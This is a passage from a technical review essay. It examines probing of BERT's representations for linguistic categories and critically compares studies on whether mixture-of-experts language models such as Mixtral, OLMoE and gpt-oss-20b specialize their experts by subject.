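| VerbNet | 23 | 94% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% |

They did not train probes on random labels, but probes this simple would be unlikely to match these results by memorizing. The higher accuracy on PropBank does not show that its labels fit BERT's representations better, since five labels are easier to predict than 189.

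The choice of label set affected where BERT seemed to represent the information. In English, the PropBank probe for the verb relied on the same layers as a probe for grammar, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers that carry information about the word itself. In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the other two, perhaps because the German PropBank labels were converted from FrameNet ones. An analyst looking for the layer that specializes in roles could therefore reach different conclusions from the English and German versions of PropBank.

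Comparing two real sets of categories is more informative than comparing one set with random labels. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two systems of dependency edges in 13 languages. In "the dog has chased the cat", the head of the sentence is "chased" under Universal Dependencies and "has" under Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies. For Russian, probes on BERT attached 71 per cent of words correctly under the first system and 69 per cent under the second. Across languages, accuracy was about four points higher under the first system when the probe could combine all the layers, but results for Basque and Turkish tended to favour the second.

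Ordinary parsers, which learn to produce such analyses directly, did equally well on both systems, so the second is not simply harder to learn. However, the first system produces flatter trees, and the size of its advantage correlated with differences in tree shape, so some of the advantage may come from flat trees suiting this type of probe.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained a probe on less detailed labels, which marked only whether a phrase was a named entity, such as a person, place or date. The probe sorted the entities into up to 32 groups of its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups it found in BERT's activations scored 0.48 for agreement with the standard entity types. Putting everything in one group would score 0.23, and an ordinary probe trained on the standard types scored 0.87. The standard types are therefore easy to read from BERT's activations,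 but they only partly match the groups the probe found without them.

Some of the differences were systematic. ELMo's activations separated people from other entities, while BERT's grouped people with countries and nationalities. Both grouped numbers up to about seven with ordinals such as "first", separately from larger numbers. Even these groups depend partly on choices Michael and colleagues made, because they picked the yes-or-no question and rewarded the probe for using many distinct groups.

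### Categories that networks encode but do not use

A network can encode a category without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. For a network trained on the same amount of data in mixed tenses, the accuracy was 82.9 per cent. The probe's training and test sentences had different verbs, so it could not have relied on memorizing them.

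Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent for the past-tense version and 63.8 per cent for the mixed one. A probe's success may therefore reflect earlier training rather than the task the analyst wants to explain.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings as noise. Probes could still detect the "c" far more often than chance, although less well in smaller networks.

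In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a category to predict words. They removed the category from the model's final layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. To remove it, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

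| Category removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can read both part of speech and phrase boundaries from BERT, but of the two, only part of speech mattered to BERT's predictions in these tests, where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random removal did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in its earlier layers.

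Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a category's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, but they had only six categories, too few to rule one out. Their result for the type of dependency edge is also hard to interpret. Removing this information meant deleting 738 of the layer's 768 directions, which cut word-prediction accuracy to 7 per cent, but deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12 per cent. The method deletes directions that run across many units, so finding which units BERT's predictions depend on would require ablating the units themselves.

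The effect of removing part-of-speech information varied greatly between tags. With the word hidden, the removal reduced accuracy from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. An analyst who checked only nouns and verbs would have found a much weaker effect.

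## Whether experts in language models divide the work by subject

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its experts, so training could in principle lead some experts to specialize in law and others in biology. Researchers have looked for this division by subject since 2024 and have reached opposite conclusions, in one case about the same model.

### Early results from Mixtral, OpenMoE and OLMoE

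Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts in each layer, two of which process each token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) ran different parts of the Pile through the model and counted the tokens that went to each expert in the first, middle and last layers. To their surprise, they found no obvious division by topic. The experts' shares were very similar for ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated problems, differed slightly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to its artificial and narrow language.

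The routing did follow other patterns. The router often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and always did so with indentation. In the middle layer, 24 to 28 per cent of tokens had the same first-choice expert as the token before them, about twice the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words, so routing in that layer probably depends on the surrounding text as well as the token itself, but it still did not separate biology from philosophy.

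*OpenMoE* (2024) describes a family of open models, the main one with 32 experts per layer. Its routing analysis applies one category set after another to the same layer, and the results depend heavily on which set is used:

| Category set | Differences between experts |
|---|---|
| Source of the text, such as code or books | Very small |
| Programming language (4) | Very small |
| Natural language (12) | Fairly clear |
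| Type of task given to a chatbot | Fairly clear, especially for mathematics |
| Position in the text | Some |
| Identity of the token | Very strong |

The router sent the token "ed" to the same few experts whatever word it belonged to. It also grouped similar tokens, sending "has", "have" and "had" to one expert and "can", "will" and "would" to another. Expert 21 received slightly more code than the others, and the OpenMoE team traced this to the router's tendency to send it equals signs and line breaks, which are common in code. An analyst who looked only at where the text came from might have concluded that Expert 21 was weakly specialized in code.

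Findings from this model may not generalize to others. It answered about 26 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, which is barely better than guessing. A model that has learned so little about academic subjects may gain little from routing by them.

Later in 2024, the verdict changed. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, reported that the experts in OLMoE-1B-7B specialize in both domains and vocabulary. They defined two scores for expert $i$:

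$$\text{domain specialization} = \frac{N_{i,D}}{N_D}, \qquad \text{vocabulary specialization} = \frac{N_{i,x}}{N_x}.$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$, and $N_{i,D}$ is how many of them go to expert $i$. The second score is the share of all occurrences of one vocabulary item $x$, such as "Jesus", that go to the expert. OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts for each token, so if each domain's tokens were spread evenly, every expert would receive 12.5 per cent of them.

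On distinctive kinds of text, such as ArXiv papers and GitHub code, many experts received a share of tokens far from the chance level of 12.5 per cent. The first expert in the first layer received nearly every ArXiv token. On C4 web text, the shares were much more even. Muennighoff and colleagues then ran the same analysis on Mixtral and found that each expert's share stayed close to the chance level of 25 per cent in every domain and layer.

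Domain specialization measures the share of a domain's tokens that an expert receives, so an expert can score nearly 100 per cent for ArXiv even when most of its input comes from other sources. Suppose that ArXiv papers supply 2 per cent of a text collection and that the expert receives an average share, 12.5 per cent, of all tokens. Even if it receives every ArXiv token, these make up only 16 per cent of its input (0.02 divided by 0.125).

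Some of the domain preferences seem to come from vocabulary. In one middle layer, a single expert was the router's first choice for 98 per cent of occurrences of "Jesus" and 81 per cent of "pray". Another expert received many family words, such as "brother" and "daughter", and was among the three most active experts on books. A third expert received units and measurements, and was active on scientific papers and code but not on books. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that specialization by domain and by vocabulary are closely linked, because each domain has its own mix of words.

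The OpenMoE team gave much the same explanation for expert 21, although the two papers disagree about whether experts specialize by domain. An analyst could separate the effect of vocabulary from that of subject by tracking one word across several subjects. If "court" goes to the same experts in a legal judgment and in a tennis report, the router is responding to the word rather than the subject.

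### The Pile analysis repeated on gpt-oss-20b

In 2026, Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, a newer model that uses four of its 32 experts for each token. They processed about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile and examined an early, a middle and a late layer. For each expert $E_i$ and each part $u$, they divided the share of the expert's tokens that came from $u$ by the share of $u$ in the whole text. By Bayes' rule,

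$$\frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)} = \frac{p(E_i \mid u)}{p(E_i)}.$$

This ratio is Muennighoff and colleagues' domain specialization, the numerator on the right, divided by the expert's share of all tokens. It equals 1 when the expert receives the same share of the domain's tokens as of all tokens. For an expert that receives an average share of the tokens, the maximum is 8 in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, and 4 in Mixtral.

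Lasy and colleagues found that most ratios were close to 1 in all three layers. If gpt-oss-20b divided its work strictly by these parts of the Pile, each part would have four experts with a ratio of 8 and 28 with a ratio of 0. Some of the randomly chosen experts that the researchers plotted had much higher ratios on one part, such as GitHub or ArXiv, but these were exceptions.

For any part of the Pile, the average ratio across experts, weighted by how many tokens each receives, has to be 1. Lasy and colleagues report that most ratios were at or below 1, so a minority must have been above it. Their result is good evidence that the typical expert does not specialize in any part of the Pile, but it does not rule out a few specialists. The OLMoE paper emphasizes its most specialized experts, while Lasy and colleagues focus on the whole distribution. Neither reports a summary figure that would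 allow a comparison of the two models.

Ratios close to 1 can also hide preferences for a small part of the text. Suppose that technical terms make up 5 per cent of the tokens in biology abstracts, and that they all go to one expert. If that expert also receives the usual 12.5 per cent of the remaining tokens, it gets about 17 per cent of all the tokens in the abstracts. Its ratio is only 1.35, even though it handles every technical term.

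*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), which studies routing in small models, tries to avoid this dilution by using a classifier to separate tokens that clearly belong to one domain from generic ones such as digits, punctuation and names. Only the first group is expected to be routed by domain. Lasy and colleagues did not separate tokens this way, but they note that the parts of the Pile are only a rough stand-in for subjects, and their main evidence against single-subject experts comes from learned features.

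### The "standing committee"

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, make the strongest case against division by subject. They sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. They recorded how much weight the router gave each expert for each question. For each domain, they averaged these weights and listed the experts with the highest averages, as many as the model uses per token.

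They then compared the lists for each pair of domains by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last column of this table, based on their layer-by-layer results, gives the number of layers in which the "standing committee" (defined below) held more than half of the routing weight.

| Model | Experts (used per token) | Average overlap | Lowest overlap in any layer | Layers where the committee held a majority |
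|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 (8) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 (6) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 0.87 | 0.53 | 5 of 48 |

In OLMoE, an overlap of 0.87 means two domains typically share seven or all eight of their top experts, whereas two random lists of eight would share one.

Wang and colleagues call the most stable of these experts a standing committee. To be a candidate, an expert has to be on the lists of at least eight of the nine domains. They then drop any candidate if another has both a better average rank and a steadier one. The committees have one to five members per layer.

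According to the paper's tables, these committees held most of the routing weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, although its abstract describes them as consistently doing so. In OLMoE their share was between 14.5 and 44 per cent. That is a lot for one to three experts out of 64, but it leaves most of the weight for experts that might specialize.

The paper's other measure of concentration, the Gini coefficient, is also less informative than it appears. It runs from 0, when all experts have equal weight, towards 1, when one expert has all of it. OLMoE scored 0.90, but splitting the weight equally among eight of 64 experts gives 0.875. If the calculation counted weight only from the experts on each domain's list, a score near 0.9 was almost inevitable. The published details for three DeepSeek layers suggest that it did, because they list only six to nine experts per layer. If it counted all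 the experts, OLMoE used little more than eight of its 64 experts for the whole exam, which would be very different from the even use that Muennighoff and colleagues found on web pages.

Committee membership also depends on the length of the lists. When Wang and colleagues changed the number of experts per token in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39 per cent of the original members remained. Fewer than 30 per cent remained when they changed it to 12 or 16.

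A model can have a shared core of experts and still have specialization among the rest. Wang and colleagues believe the models work this way, with the core handling grammar and the structure of reasoning, and other experts handling specialist knowledge. Their procedure admits a domain to the analysis only if its questions have distinctive routing weights. All nine domains appear in the results, so the weights apparently did differ by subject, even though the top experts were mostly the same. Zhou and colleagues also found that different domains rely on different neurons inside the same expert, more than routing alone could explain.

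Merging the subjects may also have hidden some differences. An expert that the router uses mainly for law would be harder to detect in an average that also includes accounting, marketing and management. Wang and colleagues do not report the overlap between the original 57 subjects.

They also tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs its committees. Switching off the committee in a single layer reduced the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 19 per cent, and the model often gave no answer. As they acknowledge, they did not compare this with switching off other heavily used experts. The test shows that the model relies on heavily weighted experts, but not that those experts are generalists.

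### Which token the analyst reads

Researchers studying routing on exam questions must specify which tokens they count. Jiang et al., Muennighoff et al. and Lasy et al. counted every token. Wang et al. used the routing weights at the last token of each prompt unless they state otherwise.

This choice could explain much of the overlap between domains. Researchers often end MMLU prompts with "Answer:". Wang and colleagues do not give their prompt template, but if they followed this convention, the last token was a colon in every subject. A router that responds strongly to token identity, as OpenMoE's does, would then choose nearly the same experts for the colon in algebra and religion questions, even if it used different experts for the words inside the questions.

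This is only a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues do not report committees for other token positions. Their results give it some support. In OLMoE's first layer, where a token carries little information from the rest of the prompt, one expert ranked first in all nine domains. In a case study of individual words, "the", "a", "which" and question marks went to the same committee experts across domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts.

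Token identity cannot fully explain the routing, though. In the Qwen3 layer with the least overlap, pairs of domains shared only five or six of their top eight experts on average. By the last token, attention has brought in information from the question, so the router can respond to the subject even when every prompt ends the same way.

Wang and colleagues tried to rule out the multiple-choice format as the cause by repeating the analysis on 1,000 web texts from C4. They used only DeepSeek-V2-Lite and sorted the texts by language into four groups: European, Asian, Middle Eastern and other. They again found small committees, which had one to four members and received between 12 and 66 per cent of the routing weight. They conclude that the committees do not result from the format.

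The check shows that small groups of dominant experts also occur outside exams, but not that they are the same experts. Wang and colleagues published C4 committees for 14 layers, with 28 members in total. Only eight of these also belong to the MMLU committee in the same layer. If the committees were unrelated, about one would, so some experts probably do have a general role. But the other 20 changed with the text, which is hard to reconcile with calling the committee domain-invariant.

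The C4 check also changed the categories from subjects to languages, so it cannot show how much of the overlap between subjects came from the format. It may not have removed the effect of shared endings either. The texts were at most 512 tokens long but averaged only about 350 to 470, so many of them ended where the web page did, presumably often with a full stop.

Reading only the last token is a reasonable way to study which experts a model uses when it is about to answer, but it can't reliably show which experts process text about chemistry, because it leaves out nearly all of that text. Counting every token lets common words such as "the" dominate the total.

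### What the comparisons can separate

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model (experts per layer) | Category set | Tokens | Score | Division by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Mixtral (8) | Parts of the Pile | All | Share of tokens per expert | Almost none |
| *OpenMoE* | OpenMoE (32) | Text sources, languages, tasks, token identity | All | Share of tokens per expert | Little |
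| Muennighoff and colleagues | OLMoE (64), Mixtral (8) | Text sources such as ArXiv, GitHub and books | All | Share of each domain's tokens | Clear in OLMoE, little in Mixtral |
| Lasy and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b (32) | 16 parts of the Pile | All | Share relative to the base rate | Little, with some exceptions |
| Wang and colleagues | OLMoE (64), DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64), Qwen3 (128) | Nine groups of exam subjects | Last in each prompt | Overlap of top experts | Little |

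Two studies reached opposite conclusions about OLMoE-1B-7B. Both examined the same model, so its training and number of experts cannot explain the disagreement, and the cause must lie in the measurements. At least three differences could be responsible. First, arXiv papers, code and novels differ in format and vocabulary far more than exam questions do. Second, Muennighoff and colleagues counted all tokens, while Wang and colleagues used only the last. Third, the share of tokens sent to each expert can reveal preferences among experts that a list of top experts leaves out.

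No published comparison separates these three causes. An analyst could do so by running OLMoE on both kinds of text, recording the routing at every token, and calculating both scores first for all tokens and then for only the last one. If the overlap between exam subjects fell sharply when all tokens were included, token position would be the main cause. If it stayed near 0.87, the exam questions or the score would be more likely causes.

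Muennighoff and colleagues compared OLMoE and Mixtral using the same domains, tokens and score, so the contrasting results must come from the models rather than the choice of categories. They suggest that Mistral AI made Mixtral by upcycling, which means copying the neurons of an ordinary trained model into every expert and continuing the training. All eight experts would then start out identical and might never become very different.

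The OpenMoE team proposed the same explanation after finding strong routing by token identity in DeepSeek-MoE, another model trained from scratch, but not in Mixtral. The explanation fits these results, but Mixtral is the only model in these comparisons that may have been upcycled, and it also has the fewest experts. Each of its eight experts has to cover a wide range of text, which could also explain the difference. Separating the two explanations would require comparing an upcycled model with one trained from scratch, using the same number of experts and the same data for both.

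Routing sparsity, the fraction of experts that a model uses for each token, does not explain all the differences either. OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b both use 12.5 per cent of their experts, yet the papers describe their routing very differently. The two papers emphasize different parts of the distribution, so it is unclear how much the models themselves differ.

The evidence is better for one feature of training, the penalty for uneven use of experts. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compares two ways to calculate it. In the usual method, each processor calculates the penalty on its own small batch, which in some experiments contained only one or two texts. With batches that small, the penalty pushes the model to spread each subject over many experts, as Lasy and colleagues described. The other method calculates the penalty over the whole training batch, so code can go to a few experts as long as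 other kinds of text go to the rest.

Models trained with the usual method showed hardly any specialization by domain, while those trained with the whole-batch penalty used clearly different experts for code, mathematics and literature. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar result for two models with 16 billion parameters each. The model trained with a penalty that enforced balance within each text was less specialized on three domains from the Pile than the model that balanced its experts without that penalty.

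These experiments changed how training balanced the experts but kept the categories and the score the same, so they are stronger evidence about causes than comparisons between finished models from different companies. They also show that the effect of balancing depends on the group of tokens over which training calculates the penalty, so OLMoE's large training batches do not by themselves show that balancing had little effect on its experts. Mixtral's even routing could come from its balancing method, from upcycling, or from both.

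Some disagreements are about what counts as a subject expert. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) conclude that such experts exist in all ten models they tested, because giving more weight to one expert improved each model's results in mathematics. They chose that expert by how often it was active on mathematics questions and how strongly it favoured the most informative tokens in them. Neither criterion compares mathematics with other subjects, so the chosen expert could be just as active in law and biology.

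## Experts sorted by categories taken from the model itself

Exam subjects and parts of the Pile are categories people created for their own purposes. A router works only from a token's activations, which may group inputs in ways that no subject list includes. Several recent studies therefore take their categories from the model, either by clustering its vocabulary or by using the features a sparse autoencoder learned.

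### Why tokens with similar activations get similar experts

In most mixture-of-experts language models, the router computes a score for each expert by multiplying the token's activations by a table of weights. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show that the distance between two tokens' scores is at most the distance between their activations, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router's weights can stretch any difference. They tighten this limit by separating the main directions in which activations vary from a small remainder.

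Suppose the weights can at most double a difference, and the activations of two tokens are 0.1 apart. Their lists of expert scores are then at most 0.2 apart, so an expert that scores 0.3 higher than another for the first token will still score higher for the second. But when two experts are nearly tied, a tiny difference in activations can change which one is chosen. In one test, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in the activations. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40 per cent of tokens.

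For any linear map, even a router with random weights, the difference between two inputs' activations limits how much their scores can differ. This limit doesn't depend on how people label the inputs, so a sentence from a contract and a sentence from a recipe will get similar scores if they produce similar activations.

To test this, the researchers compared all pairs of tokens in 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar activations consistently had similar router scores, but so did some pairs with different activations. According to the paper's abstract, similar activations are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but this result supports only "sufficient". OLMoE's router, for example, turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, so activations can differ in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting its choices.

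The same pattern appeared in a comparison of whole texts, 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics. Texts with more similar average activations used more similar sets of experts. Pairs of one web text and one mathematical text tended to have less similar activations than pairs from the same collection, so the geometric account is compatible with some division by subject. It may also explain why Muennighoff and colleagues found clear differences between ArXiv papers, code and books, whose vocabulary and layout probably produce very different activations.

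The account also helps explain the effect of the penalty for uneven use of experts. Suppose every token in a training batch comes from a legal document, so that all their activations share a common component. If this component raised one expert's score above the others, that expert would receive too many tokens and the penalty would rise. The router therefore learns to make the shared component raise every expert's score equally, so that it no longer affects which expert is chosen. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove this for a simplified penalty and small scores. They also found signs of it in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with such a penalty, but not in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the experts by another method. The models' training algorithms also differed, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

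The researchers argue that expert use is hard to predict from content. They ran 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions through three mixture-of-experts models, and listed the experts that did 80 per cent of the processing for each solution. Solutions to the same question by different language models shared about 60 per cent of these experts, no more than solutions to different questions by the same language model. But solutions by the same language model also share its style, which may have raised their overlap. The researchers do not report the overlap between solutions that differ in both question and author, which would show how much the question matters.

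Another of their results would not have shown up in a study that recorded routing only on prompts, as the "standing committee" study did. In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia article about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts, but the routing diverged once the model began to write its answer to the question. The effect may be specific to some models, since an ERNIE model without a separate reasoning stage did not show a comparable overlap.

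### Clusters of the model's own vocabulary

Herbst and colleagues took their categories from OLMoE's output embeddings, the lists of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, that the model uses to score possible next tokens. Tokens with related meanings or uses tend to have similar lists. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the vocabulary into $k$ groups, with $k$ set to 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. One of the 5,000 clusters contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey".

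They then ran a million tokens through OLMoE and calculated two Jensen-Shannon scores for each expert. The routing score uses the tokens the router sends to the expert. The output score uses the tokens the expert's output makes more likely to come next. They subtracted the simulated random expert's score from each.

Output scores rose sharply in the late layers, and were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts in broad subjects would have scored highly with ten clusters already. They conclude that late experts mostly perform fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They give full results for three experts:

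| Clusters | LaTeX brackets: routing | LaTeX brackets: output | Role-playing games: routing | Role-playing games: output | Fragments of names: routing | Fragments of names: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.026 | 0.111 | 0.054 | 0.146 | 0.122 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.294 | 0.097 | 0.332 | 0.186 | 0.091 |
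| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.102 | 0.417 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The rise is weak evidence for fine-grained tasks because, by the data-processing inequality, finer clusters usually give higher scores whatever the experts do. Scores occasionally fall, as they do at the end of the sixth column.

Subtracting the random expert's score does not solve this problem. An expert with an average share receives 125,000 of the million tokens, and with 5,000 clusters it would get a routing score of about 0.007 by chance alone. The subtraction removes roughly that amount but leaves the increase that comes from dividing an expert's real preferences more finely. The paper's appendix, which describes the scores and the random expert in full, has no other correction for the number of clusters.

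The ten broad clusters may not correspond to subjects, either. Herbst and colleagues say that low values of $k$ capture broad topics such as biology, but their only published example from the set of ten consists of word stems and verbs, such as "analys", "correl" and "walked". Their examples from the sets of 50 and 100 are three-digit numbers and strings of capital letters. If the broad clusters mostly sort tokens by form, an expert that specializes in biology would produce the same rising scores.

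Suppose biology supplies a tenth of the tokens in each of the ten clusters, and one expert receives all the biology tokens and nothing else. Its mix of clusters matches the overall mix, so it scores 0. If the clusters are fine enough to separate biological terms from everything else, the same expert scores 0.758. An analyst following Herbst and colleagues' reasoning would then call it a fine-grained task expert, even though it handles all of biology.

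The rise shows that these experts are selective within the broad clusters, but the scores cannot show whether they are selective for tasks or for subjects.

Comparing scores at the same $k$ is more informative. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert has a routing score of 0.065 and an output score of 0.349, so it receives a fairly ordinary mix of input tokens but promotes a narrow range of output tokens. The output score has a higher maximum than the routing score (0.94 against 0.72 if all experts receive equal numbers of tokens), but that difference is far too small to explain the gap between the expert's two scores.

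The experts' labels and text snippets are better evidence that experts specialize in specific tasks. One ERNIE expert is active on words such as "and", where it promotes likely continuations such as "alike". But the examples vary in breadth. Herbst and colleagues themselves describe OLMoE's legal and patent expert as close to a domain expert, and they found a Qwen3 expert that responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

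A label can also fit well and still name the wrong category. The expert in the last two columns of the table got the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures", which scored 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues looked more closely, they concluded that the expert responds to letter sequences such as "iy" and "awa". One of the expert's snippets is a disclaimer from the website GuruFocus.

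### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues use the name "superposed specialization" for their hypothesis that each expert handles a collection of unrelated features. Their main evidence is that an expert's 20 most predictive features fall, on average, in about 11 of some 50 clusters of meaning. They chose those features in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature raises the expert's score relative to the score it needs to be chosen.
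2. Average this over the tokens that the expert receives, and subtract the average over the tokens that it does not receive.
3. Assign each feature to at most one expert, with preference for the expert it supports most, and keep each expert's top 20.

Lasy and colleagues report average counts of 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. They compare these with 1, the count for an expert with a single subject, and 16.6, the count for random assignment. Both reference points depend on the clusters.

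The figure of 16.6 is correct only if the 50 clusters are equally large. If five of them each held 10 per cent of the features and the other 45 shared the rest equally, random assignment would give 13.4. The experts' features would then be only slightly more related than a random selection. Drawing random sets of 20 features from the actual clusters would give the correct figure.

The other reference point is too strict for a broad subject. Lasy and colleagues give medical text as an example of a broad domain. It includes anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, which could easily form three clusters. If the 50 clusters made up ten subjects of five clusters each, an expert specializing in one subject would average 4.9 clusters. The observed counts are more than twice that, so the evidence is against experts specializing in broad subjects even by this looser standard.

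The effect of assigning each feature to only one expert is harder to judge. OLMoE sends every token to eight experts, so eight experts could all specialize in chemistry and have the same 20 best features. The rule would divide those features among them, leaving each with two or three. If the autoencoder had few other chemistry features, features from other subjects would fill the remaining places, and all eight specialists would appear to have mixed subjects. OLMoE's autoencoder has 32,768 features for only 1,280 places, so there may be enough chemistry features to prevent this. The rule could also lower the count by removing general features that would otherwise appear in many experts' lists. The paper gives no count without the rule.

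Lasy and colleagues also tried to predict routing from a limited number of active features per token. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score was 0.28 with one feature and 0.79 with 128. They take this as a sign that experts respond to several distinct concepts. This is weaker evidence than the cluster counts, because even the routing of an expert that handled only chemistry might take many features to predict. Describing a single token in a chemistry paper may take several features, for instance one for the word, one for its grammatical role and one for the topic.

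### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

Both papers reject broad subjects as a description of the typical expert. They disagree about whether a single task can replace them. Lasy and colleagues tested this by generating labels with Herbst and colleagues' method and scoring them alongside their own, called RouterInterp, which describes each expert from the text that activates its 45 best features. The scores are average F1 values:

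| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Marking every snippet as a match | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Herbst and colleagues had reported much higher scores, but on an easier test, in which marking everything as a match would score 0.67. They also took their true examples from the text on which the expert had been most active. Lasy and colleagues used 15 true examples in every 100 snippets and drew them from all the text that the expert received. On this test, the single-task labels for OLMoE did little better than marking everything as a match, and 19 per cent of them scored zero because they were too narrow. As with the BERT neurons, labels based on the strongest examples did not describe the other examples.

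The comparison is somewhat unfair to Herbst and colleagues' method because it counts every token the router sends to an expert, including tokens for which the expert's output is close to zero. A label could describe an expert's strong contributions accurately and still fail this test. Scoring the labels separately on strong, medium and weak contributions would show at what strength they stop being accurate.

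One of the failed labels in Herbst and colleagues' appendix shows how a single-task label can go wrong. The labelling model labelled an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets. But the expert was also active on the first letters of words such as "jungle", on file paths and on web addresses. The expert could combine unrelated features, or it could perform a single task, such as continuing text after one or two letters.

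The same ambiguity affects the cluster counts. An expert that continues phrases after "and" would be active in contracts, recipes and match reports, and features that describe those settings would fall in many clusters. The expert would seem to handle unrelated material even though it performs one operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by content or by the processing they need. But some of their examples are hard to fit under any one task. One expert responds to instructions for C compilers and to herbs and spices, and another responds to bruises, electronic components and the endings of brand names.

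Herbst and colleagues also argue that an expert should be coherent because its neurons tend to respond to single concepts. This does not follow, because each of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert could respond to a single concept unrelated to the others. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that an expert can represent its features cleanly even if the router sends it a mixture.

### Groups that cut across human labels

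*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2026) also uses sparse-autoencoder features as categories. It introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which measures how far experts specialize in these features. The index rises and falls during training rather than increasing steadily as the model gets better at predicting text. The paper suggests that there may be an optimal level of specialization, in which case a higher score would not always be better. Scores from different stages of training can be compared reliably only if the features stay comparable, because a newly trained autoencoder could change the categories while the experts are also changing.

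Groups that differ from human labels are easier to see in an image model. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) uses 350,000 hand-drawn sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. The network compresses each sketch to 32 numbers, and a router then chooses an expert to redraw the sketch from them. The router learned to follow the five human labels in one version of the network and learned its own groups in the other.

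The router that formed its own groups sent cats that looked like faces to the same expert as faces. In a version with 23 active experts, horizontal and vertical pencils went to different experts. Seven experts using the learned groups had a redrawing error of 15.7, compared with 16.6 for five experts that followed the human labels, although the two extra experts may explain part of the improvement. The learned groups had a correlation of 0.802 with the human labels, so the labels alone would describe the experts fairly well but miss exceptions such as the face-like cats and the split between pencils.

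Nikolic and colleagues report that a simple classifier predicted a sketch's expert from the 32 numbers with 93.4 per cent accuracy, but its human label with only 85.1 per cent. They take this as evidence that the learned groups fit the data better than the human labels do. The comparison favours the experts, because the router chose them using the same 32 numbers. The network's task also matters, because learning to redraw a sketch encourages grouping by shape, while learning to name the object would do more to separate cats from faces.

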